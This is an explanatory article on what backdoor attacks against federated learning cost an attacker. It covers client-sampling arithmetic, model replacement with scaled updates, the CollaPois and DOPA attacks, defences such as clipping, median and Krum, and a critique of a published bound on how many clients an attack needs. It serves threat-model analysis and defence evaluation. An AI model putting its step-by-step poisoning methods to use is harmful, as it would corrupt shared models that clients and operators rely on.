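# What a backdoor attack on federated learning costs the attacker

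## Federated learning, backdoors and the items an attacker pays for

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners, called clients, who may be people with phones or institutions such as banks and hospitals. A central server coordinates their work. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, since the photos and messages on a phone are good training material but often too private to collect. Google now uses federated learning for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the bank WeBank for predicting credit risk.

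The server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot check what a client trained on. An attacker who controls some of the clients can exploit this to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the shared model shows only on inputs the attacker has chosen. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks in simulation since 2018, but whether anyone could afford one against a real system depends on how many clients the attacker needs, what each client costs, and how much computing and time the attack takes.

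### One round of training

Training runs in repeated cycles called rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a typical round into five steps:

1. The server picks some clients from those that are eligible. A phone might qualify only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The chosen clients download the current shared model, called the global model, and a training program.
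3. Each client trains the model on its own data, usually by stochastic gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps, each meant to reduce its errors.
4. Each client sends back an update, meaning the difference between the model it received and the model it ended up with. The server combines the updates and may ignore slow clients once enough have reported.
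5. The server applies the combined update to the global model, and the next round starts.

The formula for combining the updates is the aggregation rule. The standard one, federated averaging, is a weighted average. With k clients in round t, it reads:

Gₜ = Gₜ₋₁ + w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₖΔₖ

Here Gₜ is the global model after the round, Δᵢ is the update from client i, and wᵢ is that client's weight, which is its share of the training examples held by all clients in the round. In some papers, the server gives every client the same weight and multiplies the result by a learning rate that it sets.

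Suppose three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, so their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. They send updates of +2, 0 and −1 for one model parameter, which moves by 0.2 + 0 − 0.6, or −0.4. If the smallest client sends +50 instead of +2, its update outweighs the other two and the parameter moves by +4.4. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no rule that simply adds up weighted updates can tolerate even one client that sends arbitrary values. In principle, then, the attacker needs only one client in one round. The practical difficulties are getting a client into a round and making the effect last once honest clients resume training.

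### Phones and institutions

How hard it is for an attacker to get into a round depends on whether the system is cross-device or cross-silo. Cross-device federated learning runs on very many small devices, while cross-silo federated learning runs among a few institutions. The figures below come from Avent and colleagues and from *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022), a study of attacks on systems in commercial use.

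| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in total | Thousands to billions | 2 to about 100 |
| Clients in one round | Typically 50 to 5,000 | All of them |
| How often one client takes part | Often once at most in a training run | Every round |
| Clients that drop out of a round | 5% or more | Almost none |
| Who maintains the client | The owner of the phone or gadget | Professional staff, under contract |

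A cross-device model typically needs 500 to 10,000 rounds of training, which take one to ten days. Avent and colleagues point out that one malicious phone may make no difference to such a system. One malicious institution could have enormous influence on a cross-silo model, but a bank's server is presumably much harder to take over than a phone.

Many experiments fit neither description. A common simulation has 100 clients, of which the server picks 10 at random each round, so it combines the population of a cross-silo system with the sampling of a cross-device one. The population size matters when a paper reports the malicious share, the fraction of clients that the attacker controls. One percent of the population is a single client in this simulation but ten million phones in a system with a billion users. The malicious share of the whole population is also easy to confuse with the malicious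 share of the clients in one round.

### What a backdoor does

A backdoor's trigger is the feature or pattern that sets it off. Much of the later literature builds on two examples from *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018). In the first, an image classifier labels most cars correctly but labels any car with a racing stripe, the trigger, as a bird. In the second, a keyboard model behaves normally until the user types the trigger, "search online using", and then suggests "Bing", so the attacker has in effect placed an advertisement. Neither example requires anyone to tamper with the input. Other backdoors use an artificial trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, which the attacker must add to each image at the time of use.

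The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the output the attacker wants. To measure it for the cars, Bagdasaryan and colleagues held back three pictures from training, made 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them, and counted how many the model classified as birds. The rate has to be compared with a baseline. In their test of a pixel-patch trigger, an older attack scored 10%, which was a complete failure because one in ten pictures in the dataset is a bird.

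The timing of the measurement also matters. Many papers report the success rate only after the last round. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, re-ran six backdoor attacks under more realistic conditions and found that the rate often swings from round to round, so a high final figure can be luck. They instead report the average and spread over the last tenth of training.

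*FAROS* (2026), which proposes a defence, sets two conditions for a successful attack. The model must give the attacker's chosen output on triggered inputs, and its performance on ordinary inputs must look like that of an honest model. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) explains that if the attack damages ordinary accuracy, the operator notices and does not deploy the model, so the backdoor is useless to the attacker. Chen and colleagues tested one attack on a dataset of shopping records and found that the setting that gave a high success rate also made ordinary accuracy collapse.

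Untargeted poisoning, by contrast, aims to make the model worse on everything. Researchers score it by how far overall accuracy falls, whereas a backdoor attacker wants no fall at all. The distinction matters here because the two best-known studies of attackers' costs, *Back to the Drawing Board* and *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024), both measured untargeted poisoning. The prices they report per client should still apply to backdoors, because a hijacked phone costs the same whatever the attacker does with it. But the number of clients does not carry over, and Avent and colleagues think that a backdoor may need fewer, since it changes the model's behaviour on only a few inputs.

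### What kind of control, over what kind of client

In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a client's training data while the client's training software runs normally. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the training or the update directly, which requires breaking into the device, for example by getting past Android's security.

Breaking into a client gives an attacker a much wider choice of updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient, the quantity from which training computes an update, is always 0 or 1, whatever the data, so an attacker who can only change the data is limited to those values, while one who controls the software can send any number. That freedom allows model replacement, an attack in which a client enlarges its update so that it survives the averaging.

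In 2018, model poisoning appeared to need far fewer clients than data poisoning. In a word-prediction task with about 80,000 clients, Bagdasaryan and colleagues reached a 50% success rate with 8 clients by model poisoning. For data poisoning, they give 400 clients in their introduction but 2.5% of all clients, or about 2,000, in their results, so model poisoning needed either 50 or 250 times fewer. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a realistic attacker could reach up to 0.1% of the whole population by data poisoning and up to 0.01% by model poisoning, only a tenfold difference. On those numbers, breaking in is worth the effort, because model poisoning reduces the number of clients needed by more than it reduces the number an attacker can reach. But later work has weakened this case. In 2026, Chen and colleagues tested the same attack without the enlarged updates, which they consider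 too damaging to ordinary accuracy for a careful attacker to use, and found it largely ineffective on the shopping records.

An attacker can use compromised clients, which are real clients with real data that it has taken over, or fake clients, which it has created and enrolled itself. Fake clients are cheap because one computer can emulate many phones, but they have no user data to learn from, and a well-protected service may refuse to admit them. According to Mozaffari and colleagues, papers on compromised clients usually assume that the attacker controls less than 1% of all clients, and papers on fake clients assume more than 10%. Mozaffari and colleagues propose a mixed attack that compromises a few real clients and uses their data to produce synthetic data for many fake ones.

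How useful a compromised client is to the attacker depends on the data it holds. Client data is normally non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), which here means that its distribution differs from one client to another. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes differences in labels (hospitals that treat different diseases), in features (city streets against country roads) and in quantity. Mozaffari and colleagues spread a set of ten kinds of image unevenly over 1,000 simulated clients, and the one they compromised had no images of three of those kinds. Uneven data also helps the attacker, because honest updates already differ a great deal from each other and a malicious one stands out less.

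### Defences that change the price

Several common measures affect how many clients or rounds an attack needs. In brief:

- Norm clipping: the server shrinks any update whose overall size ‖Δ‖ exceeds a limit M, by dividing it by max(1, ‖Δ‖/M).
- Added noise: the server adds small random values to the clipped updates. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) used less noise than a formal privacy guarantee would normally require, and only enough to disturb a backdoor.
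- Median: for each parameter, the server takes the middle value among the clients' updates instead of the average.
- Krum: the server adds up the distances from each update to its nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the smallest total.
- Secure aggregation: pairs of clients add random masks to their updates that cancel out in the sum, so the server learns the total and no individual update.

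Secure aggregation protects clients' privacy but does nothing against poisoning. It can even interfere with defences such as Krum and the median, which need to see individual updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued in 2018 that it would shield attackers from inspection altogether. That applies only where operators use secure aggregation, and Chen and colleagues found in 2026 that more than half of the industrial platforms they examined do not. Of the 14 industrial and university platforms they examined, 11 offered no defence against poisoning.

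Published claims for defences also deserve some caution. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, surveyed 50 papers that propose or test defences. Around 30% used only MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which models are hard to poison even without a defence, and 40% tried only simple attacks. If a defence seems to force an attacker to control many more clients, part of that effect may come from how it was tested.

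### The bill

The attacker's outlay comes to a simple sum:

Total cost = (clients × price per client) + (computation per attacked round × attacked rounds) + one-time preparation + upkeep

The first item is usually the most visible. If the attacker mixes compromised and fake clients, the fake ones generally cost far less each.

The second item is the extra work a malicious client does beyond normal training, which can be tiny. In the 2018 image experiments, the attacker's client made six passes over its data, compared with two for an honest client, and each pass took 0.2 seconds on the laboratory's server. The same work may matter more on a slow phone, because a client that takes too long misses the deadline for the round and the server discards its update.

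Preparation is the work the attacker does once, such as figuring out how the client software operates or collecting examples that contain the trigger. In some attacks it includes training a trigger generator, a small neural network that produces a separate trigger for each input. Upkeep is the continuing work of staying in place. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention avoiding antimalware services and paying engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes.

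These items affect one another. In a cross-device system, the server picks the clients, so the attacker can't decide when to attack, and the number of clients the attacker controls largely determines the number of attacked rounds. A backdoor that fades quickly requires more rounds, and therefore more upkeep.

Papers usually report only one of the items an attacker pays for. *FedGraph* (2026), which covers the training of language models, reports the number of compromised clients. Under plain averaging, one attack succeeded 13% of the time with one compromised client and 73% with three. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) varies the malicious share of the population between 10% and 25% but gives no price. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) measures computation, but its attacker is the server and has no clients to buy. Mozaffari and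 colleagues come closest to a total cost in dollars, but their figures cover only the purchase of devices and omit the image generator that the attacker must train on the stolen data in their mixed attack.

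## From controlled clients to attacked rounds

Papers on backdoor attacks usually report how many clients the attacker controls. However, a client can send a malicious update only when the server picks it for a round, and in a large system any one client is left out of almost every round. The attacker has to acquire clients, but the damage depends on the malicious updates they send. Estimating the number of malicious updates from the number of controlled clients is mostly arithmetic, but in several experiments this step is skipped and an attacker is placed in the round by hand.

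### The odds of getting into a round

Let K be the number of clients in the system, m the number the attacker controls, and n the number the server picks for each round. If the server picks at random, the number of malicious clients in a round follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing from a pool without putting anything back. The chance of drawing exactly x malicious clients is:

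P(x) = C(m, x) × C(K − m, n − x) / C(K, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The average is much simpler:

Average malicious clients per round = n × m/K

This is the malicious share of the population multiplied by the number of clients in a round.

If a server picks 100 of 1,000,000 phones per round and the attacker controls 100 phones, 0.01% of the population is malicious and a round contains 0.01 malicious clients on average. But about 99% of rounds contain none, and nearly all the others contain exactly one, which makes up 1% of that round's clients. In a training run of 500 to 10,000 rounds, the attacker could expect to take part in about 5 to 100 of them.

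An attacker who wants an average of one malicious client per round needs to control K/n clients, which in this example is 10,000 phones, or 1% of the population. About 37% of rounds would still contain no malicious client, because some of the others would contain two or more. Getting at least one into 99% of rounds would take about 45,000 phones.

K/n clients make up 1/n of the population, so the attacker needs 10% of all clients if the server picks 10 per round, but only 0.1% if it picks 1,000. The number of clients needed still grows with the population. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* gives ten million clients or more, with 100 to 1,000 picked per round, as realistic figures for phones. With ten million clients, the attacker would need to control between 10,000 and 100,000 phones to average one per round.

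These calculations assume that the server is equally likely to pick any client. Real servers choose only among eligible phones, but the calculations still hold if the attacker's phones are eligible as often as everyone else's.

The number of malicious clients varies from round to round, which matters when an attack needs several at once. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) describes an attack that uses its coordinated method only when at least two are present. In the simulation, the server picked 30 of 120 clients at random each round. With 5% of the population malicious, or six clients, at least two appeared in 50% of rounds, close to the 47% that the formula predicts. This rose to 84% of rounds with 10% malicious and 99% with 20%. Six malicious clients were enough to average 1.5 per round because the server picked a quarter of the population each time. In the system with a million phones, the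 same average would take 15,000.

Some papers describe the attacker only by how many clients it controls in a round. *FAROS* assumes c malicious clients among the k that the server picked, and requires only that honest clients form the majority of those k. That is a reasonable way to test a defence, but the attacker's cost can't be estimated without the total number of clients. An attacker would have one malicious client among ten if it controlled one bank in a group of ten, but also, in an average round, if it controlled 100,000 phones out of a million.

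Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave the malicious share of the population in their main results, but the malicious share of a single round in their tests of one defence. In those tests, they reported that the attack worked if the attacker held at least 5% of the round, or 50 clients out of 1,000. An attacker would have to control 5% of the whole population, or 50,000 phones out of a million, to expect 50 places in such a round.

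### Model replacement

When a malicious client gets into a round, the server averages its update with the other clients' updates. If the client trains on backdoored data and sends an ordinary update, the honest updates cancel out most of its effect. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this the naive approach and found that the global model quickly lost the backdoor, so the attacker had to get into many rounds and even then made slow progress.

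Their alternative was model replacement, in which the client enlarges its update by just enough to undo the averaging. To see how much that is, let client 1 be the attacker, and let X be the model it wants the server to end up with, which does the ordinary task well and also contains the backdoor. Setting the new global model Gₜ equal to X in the formula for federated averaging, and solving for the attacker's update, gives:

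Δ₁ = (X − Gₜ₋₁)/w₁ − (w₂Δ₂ + … + wₙΔₙ)/w₁

The attacker does not know the honest updates in the brackets. But once training has nearly converged, those updates largely cancel each other out, so the attacker can ignore them:

Δ₁ ≈ (X − Gₜ₋₁)/w₁

The attacker therefore sends the change it wants, multiplied by 1/w₁. If its weight in the average is 1/100, it multiplies by 100, which was the factor in both of the 2018 experiments. Suppose one parameter is 3.0 and the attacker wants it to be 3.5. An ordinary update of +0.5 would move the parameter by only 0.005. An update of +50 moves it by 0.5, and if the honest clients' updates add a total of 0.002, the parameter ends up at 3.502.

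One round is then enough to plant the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues ran training for five rounds without an attacker, included a single malicious client in one round, and continued for 95 more. The backdoor's success rate immediately rose to almost 100% and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the main task was unaffected. Data poisoning failed to plant the backdoor in the same test.

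If the server picked several malicious clients in the same round, they divided the enlarged update among themselves. Extra attackers in a round therefore add little to this attack, which depends mainly on the number of rounds with at least one attacker.

An attacker who needs only one round must still wait to be selected. With a single phone in the million-phone system, the attacker would wait 10,000 rounds on average, and with 100 phones, about 100 rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that waiting is a weak obstacle because operators keep training these models after deployment, so the attacker's chances end only when the model is retired. A bigger obstacle is that the enlarged update works only if the server accepts it at many times the normal size, which a server that clips large updates does not do.

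### The shares measured in 2018 and 2019

The best-known low figure for controlled clients is eight. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used that many to plant a word-prediction backdoor by model replacement, whereas data poisoning took 2.5% of all clients. The clients were 83,293 Reddit users, of whom eight are 0.01%, and the server picked 100 per round. The backdoor's success rate averaged 50% over 100 rounds, which is high for a word predictor because such models reach at most about 20% accuracy on ordinary text.

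By the sampling formula, eight clients put an average of 0.0096 attackers into each round, so the attacker could expect about one attacked round in the whole experiment. At 2.5%, the data-poisoning attacker had two or three clients in a typical round, throughout all 100 rounds. That attacker controlled 250 times as many clients and so sent 250 times as many malicious updates.

The 50% figure also probably reflects some luck, with the server picking one of the attacker's clients earlier than it usually would. An attacker with eight clients has a 38% chance of having none picked in 100 rounds. Even if the backdoor worked perfectly from the first selection onwards and never faded, its accuracy would average only about 36% over the 100 rounds.

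In the image experiment, the server randomly picked 10 of the 100 clients each round. Model replacement with 1% of the clients did as well as data poisoning with 20%. The model-replacement attacker controlled one client, which the server picked about once every ten rounds, while the data-poisoning attacker controlled 20 clients and had an average of two in every round.

A year later, Ziteng Sun and three researchers at Google reached a less alarming conclusion in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*. They treated each of 3,383 people as a client holding roughly 100 images of that person's handwritten digits, and the server picked 30 clients per round. The attacker controlled either 3.3% of the clients (about 112) or 0.33% (about 11), and used model replacement to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s.

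They tested two ways for the attacker to enter. In the random-sampling attack, the server picked clients as usual, so a round could contain no attackers or several. In the fixed-frequency attack, exactly one attacker appeared every f rounds. To keep the comparison fair, they tied f to the malicious share of the population, ε:

f = 1/(ε × n)

With 30 clients per round, an attacker who controls 3.3% of clients has, on average, one in every round, and an attacker who controls 0.33% has one in every ten rounds. Fixed-frequency attacks and attacks under random selection behaved similarly, although fixed frequency was slightly more effective. A regular schedule is therefore a fair substitute for random selection, as long as its frequency matches the share of clients the attacker is supposed to control.

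The share of malicious clients made a much larger difference. The attack became less successful as that share fell below 1%, and the researchers concluded that the attack needs a large number of malicious clients to be reasonably successful.

How often an attacker is picked depends on the size of the round as well as the attacker's share of clients, so that 1% doesn't apply directly to phones. In a round of 30 clients, a 1% share puts an attacker in about one round in three. With 100 clients per round, 0.3% of the population is enough for the same frequency, and with 1,000 per round, 0.03% is enough. The frequency is the better guide to what this attack needs, because model replacement cancels out the attacker's small weight in the average. With ten million phones and 100 per round, attacking one round in three would take about 33,000 phones, which is far more than eight but fewer than the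 100,000 that a 1% share suggests.

### When honest clients have the right answer

Part of the difference between the two studies comes from the honest clients' training data. One backdoor in the 2018 image experiments made the model classify green cars as birds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues divided the data so that only the attacker had pictures of green cars, which meant no honest client trained on one with the correct label. They note that the attack does not require this split, but that the backdoor fades faster if honest clients have similar pictures.

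An honest client with a correctly labelled green car trains the model to call it a car, so its update pushes the model in the opposite direction from the attacker's. In rounds without an attacker, nothing counters these corrections. An attacker whose backdoor contradicts honest data therefore has to attack more often or control more clients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspected that this was why the green-car backdoor did worse than one triggered by a striped wall behind the car. Green cars were probably closer to the honest clients' data than cars in front of striped walls were.

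In the 2019 experiments, the researchers deliberately let honest clients keep correctly labelled 7s, including examples from the targeted handwriting. When the attacker controlled 0.33% of the clients, about nine rounds of correction followed each attacked round. The attack became harder as the researchers increased the number of people whose 7s were targeted from 10 to 50. They explain that with more targets, a model of fixed size has more exceptions to learn, and honest clients have more correct examples to repair it with.

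Later work separates these cases more cleanly. Neves (2025), in *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning*, tested three backdoors on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures of animals and vehicles:

- Dogs become trucks. Honest clients have plenty of correctly labelled dogs.
- Southwest Airlines planes become trucks. Honest clients have few such planes or none.
- Dogs become cats. The experiment removed all dogs from the honest clients' data.

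In one test, 1 of 1,000 clients was malicious, the server picked 10 clients at random each round, and the attack ran for 1,000 rounds. The success rates of the three backdoors rose slightly each time the server picked the malicious client, then fell until the next time. The drop was largest for the backdoor that made the model label dogs as trucks. By the end, all three rates were between 79% and 97%.

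This is good evidence that 0.1% of the population can be enough under random selection, even without the huge updates of model replacement. But the client was somewhat lucky to take part about 15 times, when the expected number was 10, and this took 1,000 rounds in a population of only 1,000 clients. To take part 15 times in 1,000 rounds of the million-phone system, an attacker would need 150 phones. Each of their updates would also count for a tenth as much, because the server would average 100 updates instead of 10.

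### Experiments that guarantee the attacker a place

*On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) describes two common assumptions about how attackers take part. Under a fixed pool, a set fraction of the clients is malicious from the start. Under a fixed frequency, one malicious client appears at a set interval of rounds. A paper's attack setup can be inconsistent if it takes the number of malicious clients from the first assumption and the attack schedule from the second without checking that they agree.

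In *FTA*, which describes an attack that uses a trigger generator, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) write that a real attacker could compromise at most 1% of clients. In their experiments the attacker controls only 0.1%, which is 1 client out of 1,000, 2 out of 2,000 or 3 out of 3,000, depending on the dataset. The server picks 10 clients per round, but the experiment places exactly one malicious client in every attacked round, where it supplies 10% of the updates. If the server picked all 10 at random, a malicious client would take part in only about one round in 100.

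Random selection would give a lone attacker far fewer turns than these experiments did. On CIFAR-10, the attack reached a success rate of nearly 83% after 50 rounds. If the server had picked clients at random, there would have been a 61% chance that the lone malicious client had not taken part by then. In a separate test of how long the backdoor lasts, the attacker could take part in up to 100 of 1,000 rounds. Under random selection, one client in a thousand would need about 10,000 rounds to get 100 turns. By the K/n rule, averaging one attacker per round would have required 100, 200 or 300 malicious clients in the three populations, or 10% of each.

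Neves compared attacks with guaranteed and random participation. In the persistent setting, one malicious client took part in every round of a 300-round attack. In the random setting, 1% or 3% of the clients were malicious and acted only when the server picked them. Neves states that the persistent setting assumes the attacker has compromised enough clients to be sure that one is always picked. With 1,000 clients and 10 picked per round, the attacker would need to control about 370 clients to have one in 99% of rounds, and 991 to be certain of having one in every round.

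Even so, the random attackers did nearly as well by one measure, the highest success rate reached. With 1% of the clients, they were active in around 30 of the 300 rounds, yet their success rate for dogs as trucks peaked at 92.8%, against 93.6% for the persistent attacker. The gap was wider for handwritten digits, at 83% against 96%. Peak values hide weaker rounds, but these suggest that an attacker can sometimes succeed with a tenth as many attacked rounds. Guaranteeing the attacker a place in every round therefore distorts how many clients the attack needs more than whether it can work, since the random attacker needed ten clients to do what the persistent attacker appears to do with one.

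Papers often don't make clear which kind of experiment they report. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 19 studies of backdoor attacks that several clients carry out together, and found that most report the number of malicious clients but not how many took part. Much of this work builds on the distributed backdoor attack, or DBA, a 2020 method in which each malicious client trains on one piece of the trigger. In the original image experiments, every attacker took part in every round of the repeated attack. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, found DBA much weaker when the server picked clients at random.

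The problem also appears in papers that use DBA as a standard test. Lian and colleagues examined 15 such papers published between 2021 and 2025. Eight do not report whether the experiment forced the attackers into rounds or sampled them, and four do not report how many clients carried out the attack.

Other recent experiments do keep random selection. *DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave the attacker one client and 50 rounds. The server picked 10% of all clients each round, so the attacker could expect to be picked five times. The attack reached success rates of 70% to 100% in most scenarios. Qin and colleagues call this participation extremely sparse, but a phone in the million-phone system has only a 0.01% chance of being picked in a given round, a thousandth of the chance in *DOPA*. An attacker there would need 1,000 phones to expect five picks in 50 rounds.

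The table compares these set-ups. The last column gives the average number of attackers per round that random selection would produce, regardless of how the experiment selected clients.

| Experiment | Malicious clients | Clients per round | How they enter | Average per round if picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, words | 8 of 83,293 | 100 | Random | 0.01 |
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, images | 1 of 100 | 10 | Random | 0.1 |
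| *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* | 112 or 11 of 3,383 | 30 | Random, or at a matching frequency | 1 or 0.1 |
| Qiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1 of 1,000 | 10 | Guaranteed | 0.01 |
| Neves, persistent | 1 of 1,000 | 10 | Guaranteed | 0.01 |
| Neves, random | 30, 10 or 1 of 1,000 | 10 | Random | 0.3, 0.1 or 0.01 |
| Qin and colleagues | 1 | 10% of all clients | Random | 0.1 |

### Counting updates instead of clients

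Lian and colleagues propose describing an attacker's budget by what reaches the server as well as by the number of clients. Their list includes the number of malicious updates, the number of poisoned training examples behind them, and the updates' total weight in the averaging. One of their experiments shows why counting clients alone is not enough. They repeated a version of DBA's test in which attackers send enlarged updates in four separate rounds, and then let honest clients train for 100 rounds. Four clients that each attacked once, all using the complete trigger, kept a success rate 22.8 percentage points higher than one client that attacked once. But a single client that attacked four times came within 6.1 points of the four clients, so most of the benefit of having more clients came from attacking more times.

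They also show how to compare forced and random participation fairly. In their main experiments, the attacker controlled 4 of 100 clients and the server picked 10 per round. The attack lasted 20 rounds when they forced all four clients into every round and 200 rounds when they left selection to chance, so both versions delivered about 80 malicious updates.

For attacks that do not enlarge their updates, the total weight can be worked out from the sampling formula. Over T rounds, the attacker expects n × m/K × T turns, and in a plain average each update has a weight of 1/n. Multiplying the two gives:

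Expected total weight = (m/K) × T

The attacker's expected total weight does not depend on the number of clients per round, because in larger rounds malicious clients are selected more often but each has proportionally less weight. The right figures to report for this kind of attack are therefore the malicious share of the population and the number of rounds. One malicious client in a population of a thousand accumulates an expected weight of 1 over 1,000 rounds. In the persistent setting, one malicious client among the ten in each round accumulates a weight of 30 over 300 rounds.

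One justified use of guaranteed participation is testing a defence, since a researcher may want to see whether the defence works even when the attacker has every advantage. The 2019 study switched to fixed-frequency attacks for most of its tests partly for that reason, and partly because a regular schedule makes the effect of each attack easier to see.

The other is cross-silo learning, where the server includes every institution in every round. Neves simulated 20 institutions, four of them malicious, over a 300-round attack. The malicious institutions made up 20% of both the population and each round, and two kinds of backdoor reached success rates above 90%. An attacker who controls one of these institutions participates in every round, but would need to control 10,000 phones to participate as many times in the million-phone system.

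## Attacks designed to need fewer clients

An attacker who cannot get more clients can try to make each malicious update more effective. Model replacement did this by making the update very large, which fails if the server clips large updates. Two attacks from 2025 avoid enlarging the update. In CollaPois, all the compromised clients push the global model towards the same point. In DOPA, a single client prepares a trigger that the model learns easily.

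CollaPois and DOPA are reported to need only 0.5% of all clients and one client in 100, respectively. By comparison, Dao and colleagues give the attacker 10% of clients in their benchmark, and *Hammer and Anvil* describes the common assumption that an attacker may control any minority of clients.

### How CollaPois works

CollaPois comes from Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*. They start from a weakness of data poisoning. If each compromised client trains on its own poisoned data, its update depends on that data, so the malicious updates point in different directions, just as honest ones do. CollaPois gives them all the same destination:

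1. The attacker pools the data of its compromised clients, adds the trigger to copies of the examples and changes their labels. For images, the trigger is a slight warping of the picture. For text, it is a fixed term.
2. The attacker trains a model X on the original and altered examples together. X has the same structure as the global model, does the ordinary task and contains the backdoor.
3. Every compromised client receives a copy of X.
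4. Whenever the server picks a compromised client, that client sends the difference between X and the current global model, multiplied by a random number ψ.

The malicious update is therefore:

Δ = ψ(X − Gₜ₋₁)

In the main experiments, ψ was between 0.9 and 1. CollaPois takes many small steps toward X, unlike model replacement, which covers the whole distance in one round.

The speed depends on the share of clients compromised. In a plain average, if honest updates had no effect, the remaining distance to X would halve about every 73 rounds with 1% of clients compromised, and about every 730 rounds with 0.1%. Honest updates do have an effect, so these figures only show that a smaller share needs proportionally more rounds.

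The attack takes little computation. The attacker trains X once, and after that a compromised client only subtracts one model from another, which is less work than honest training.

### Why honest updates partly cancel

If two honest clients send +1 and −1 for the same parameter, their updates cancel, while two malicious updates of +1 add up to +2. Across millions of parameters, honest updates are more often unrelated, or geometrically perpendicular, than opposed. The length of a sum of perpendicular updates of equal size grows with the square root of their number, so 49 of them add up to only the length of 7 updates of that size pointing the same way.

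Charles, Garrett and colleagues (2021), in *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning*, measured this without an attacker. They trained a word-prediction model on forum posts from 342,477 users, with 50 users per round, and found that the updates were on average almost perpendicular to one another. The size of the averaged update shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of clients, as expected for perpendicular updates.

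The cancellation depends on clients having different data. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) found that honest updates pointed in almost the same direction when all clients drew their data from one distribution, and were less similar when the data was non-IID. CollaPois should therefore need fewer clients when the honest clients' data differs more from client to client.

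### The bound on the number of clients

Lai and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem about the smallest number of compromised clients the attack needs. With m compromised clients out of K, it reads:

m/K ≥ (2 − μ² − σ²) / (a + b + 2 − μ² − σ²)

- a and b are the lower and upper limits of the random number ψ.
- μ is the mean angle, in radians, between an honest client's update and the sum of the malicious updates.
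- σ² is the variance of that angle, which the theorem assumes to follow a normal distribution.

The proof assumes a worst case in which the honest updates work against the attack. An honest update opposes the attack with almost full strength at a small angle and not at all at a right angle, so the attacker needs fewer clients when the angles are wider.

Let s = μ² + σ². With a = 0.9 and b = 1, the bound becomes (2 − s)/(3.9 − s). The attacker needs about 20% of all clients at s = 1.53 and about 0.5% at s = 1.99. At s = 2 the bound is zero, and just above that it is negative and therefore uninformative. If every honest client has the same angle, the drop from 20% to 0.5% corresponds to an increase in that angle from 71 to 81 degrees.

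Most of this steep fall comes from an approximation. An honest client opposes the attacker with a strength equal to the cosine of its angle β, which the proof approximates as 1 − β²/2. This is accurate only for small angles. At a right angle the cosine is 0 but the approximation gives −0.23, so in the proof honest clients at that angle help the attacker.

The same argument without the approximation gives m/K ≥ c/(c + (a + b)/2), where c is the average of the true cosine. The table compares the two bounds for clients that all have the same angle.

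| Angle | s | Published bound | With the true cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 1.10 | 32% | 34% |
| 70.9° | 1.53 | 20% | 26% |
| 80.8° | 1.99 | 0.5% | 14% |
| 85° | 2.20 | −12% | 8% |
| 90° | 2.47 | −33% | 0% |

The corrected bound would fall to 0.5% only at an angle of about 89.7 degrees. The approximation in the published formula is therefore poor when the formula gives a very small number of clients.

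The measured angles do not support the theorem. Lai and colleagues found that angles widen as client data becomes more varied, but their attack worked with 0.1% to 1% of clients, which they state is below the share the theorem requires. That puts s below about 1.98 in their experiments. The nearly perpendicular updates that Charles and colleagues measured suggest a higher value of s. If 50 updates are exactly perpendicular to one another, their average angle to any single direction, including the attacker's, is at least 82 degrees. At that angle the published bound is negative, so it sets no minimum number of clients.

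An attack can succeed with fewer clients than the bound because the theorem describes a worst case. The bound is a number of clients that would be enough even if honest clients opposed the attack, so fewer may be enough if they don't. Early in training, honest clients may even help the attack, since they are making the model better at the ordinary task and X is also good at that task. The proof also treats all updates as equally large, but real updates vary in size.

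A round counts as successful in the theorem if the global model moves closer to X, whether or not the trigger works afterwards. The model may move back in the next round. A second theorem is that the model eventually settles near X, but the proof assumes that the global model moves by roughly a compromised client's entire update. In a plain average of 56 clients, it would move by only a 56th of that update.

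### The experiments

The case for CollaPois therefore rests on its experiments. Lai and colleagues divided tweets labelled by sentiment among 5,600 clients, and FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, among 3,400. The server picked 1% of the clients at random each round, about 56 for the tweets and 34 for FEMNIST. The attacker controlled 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of all clients.

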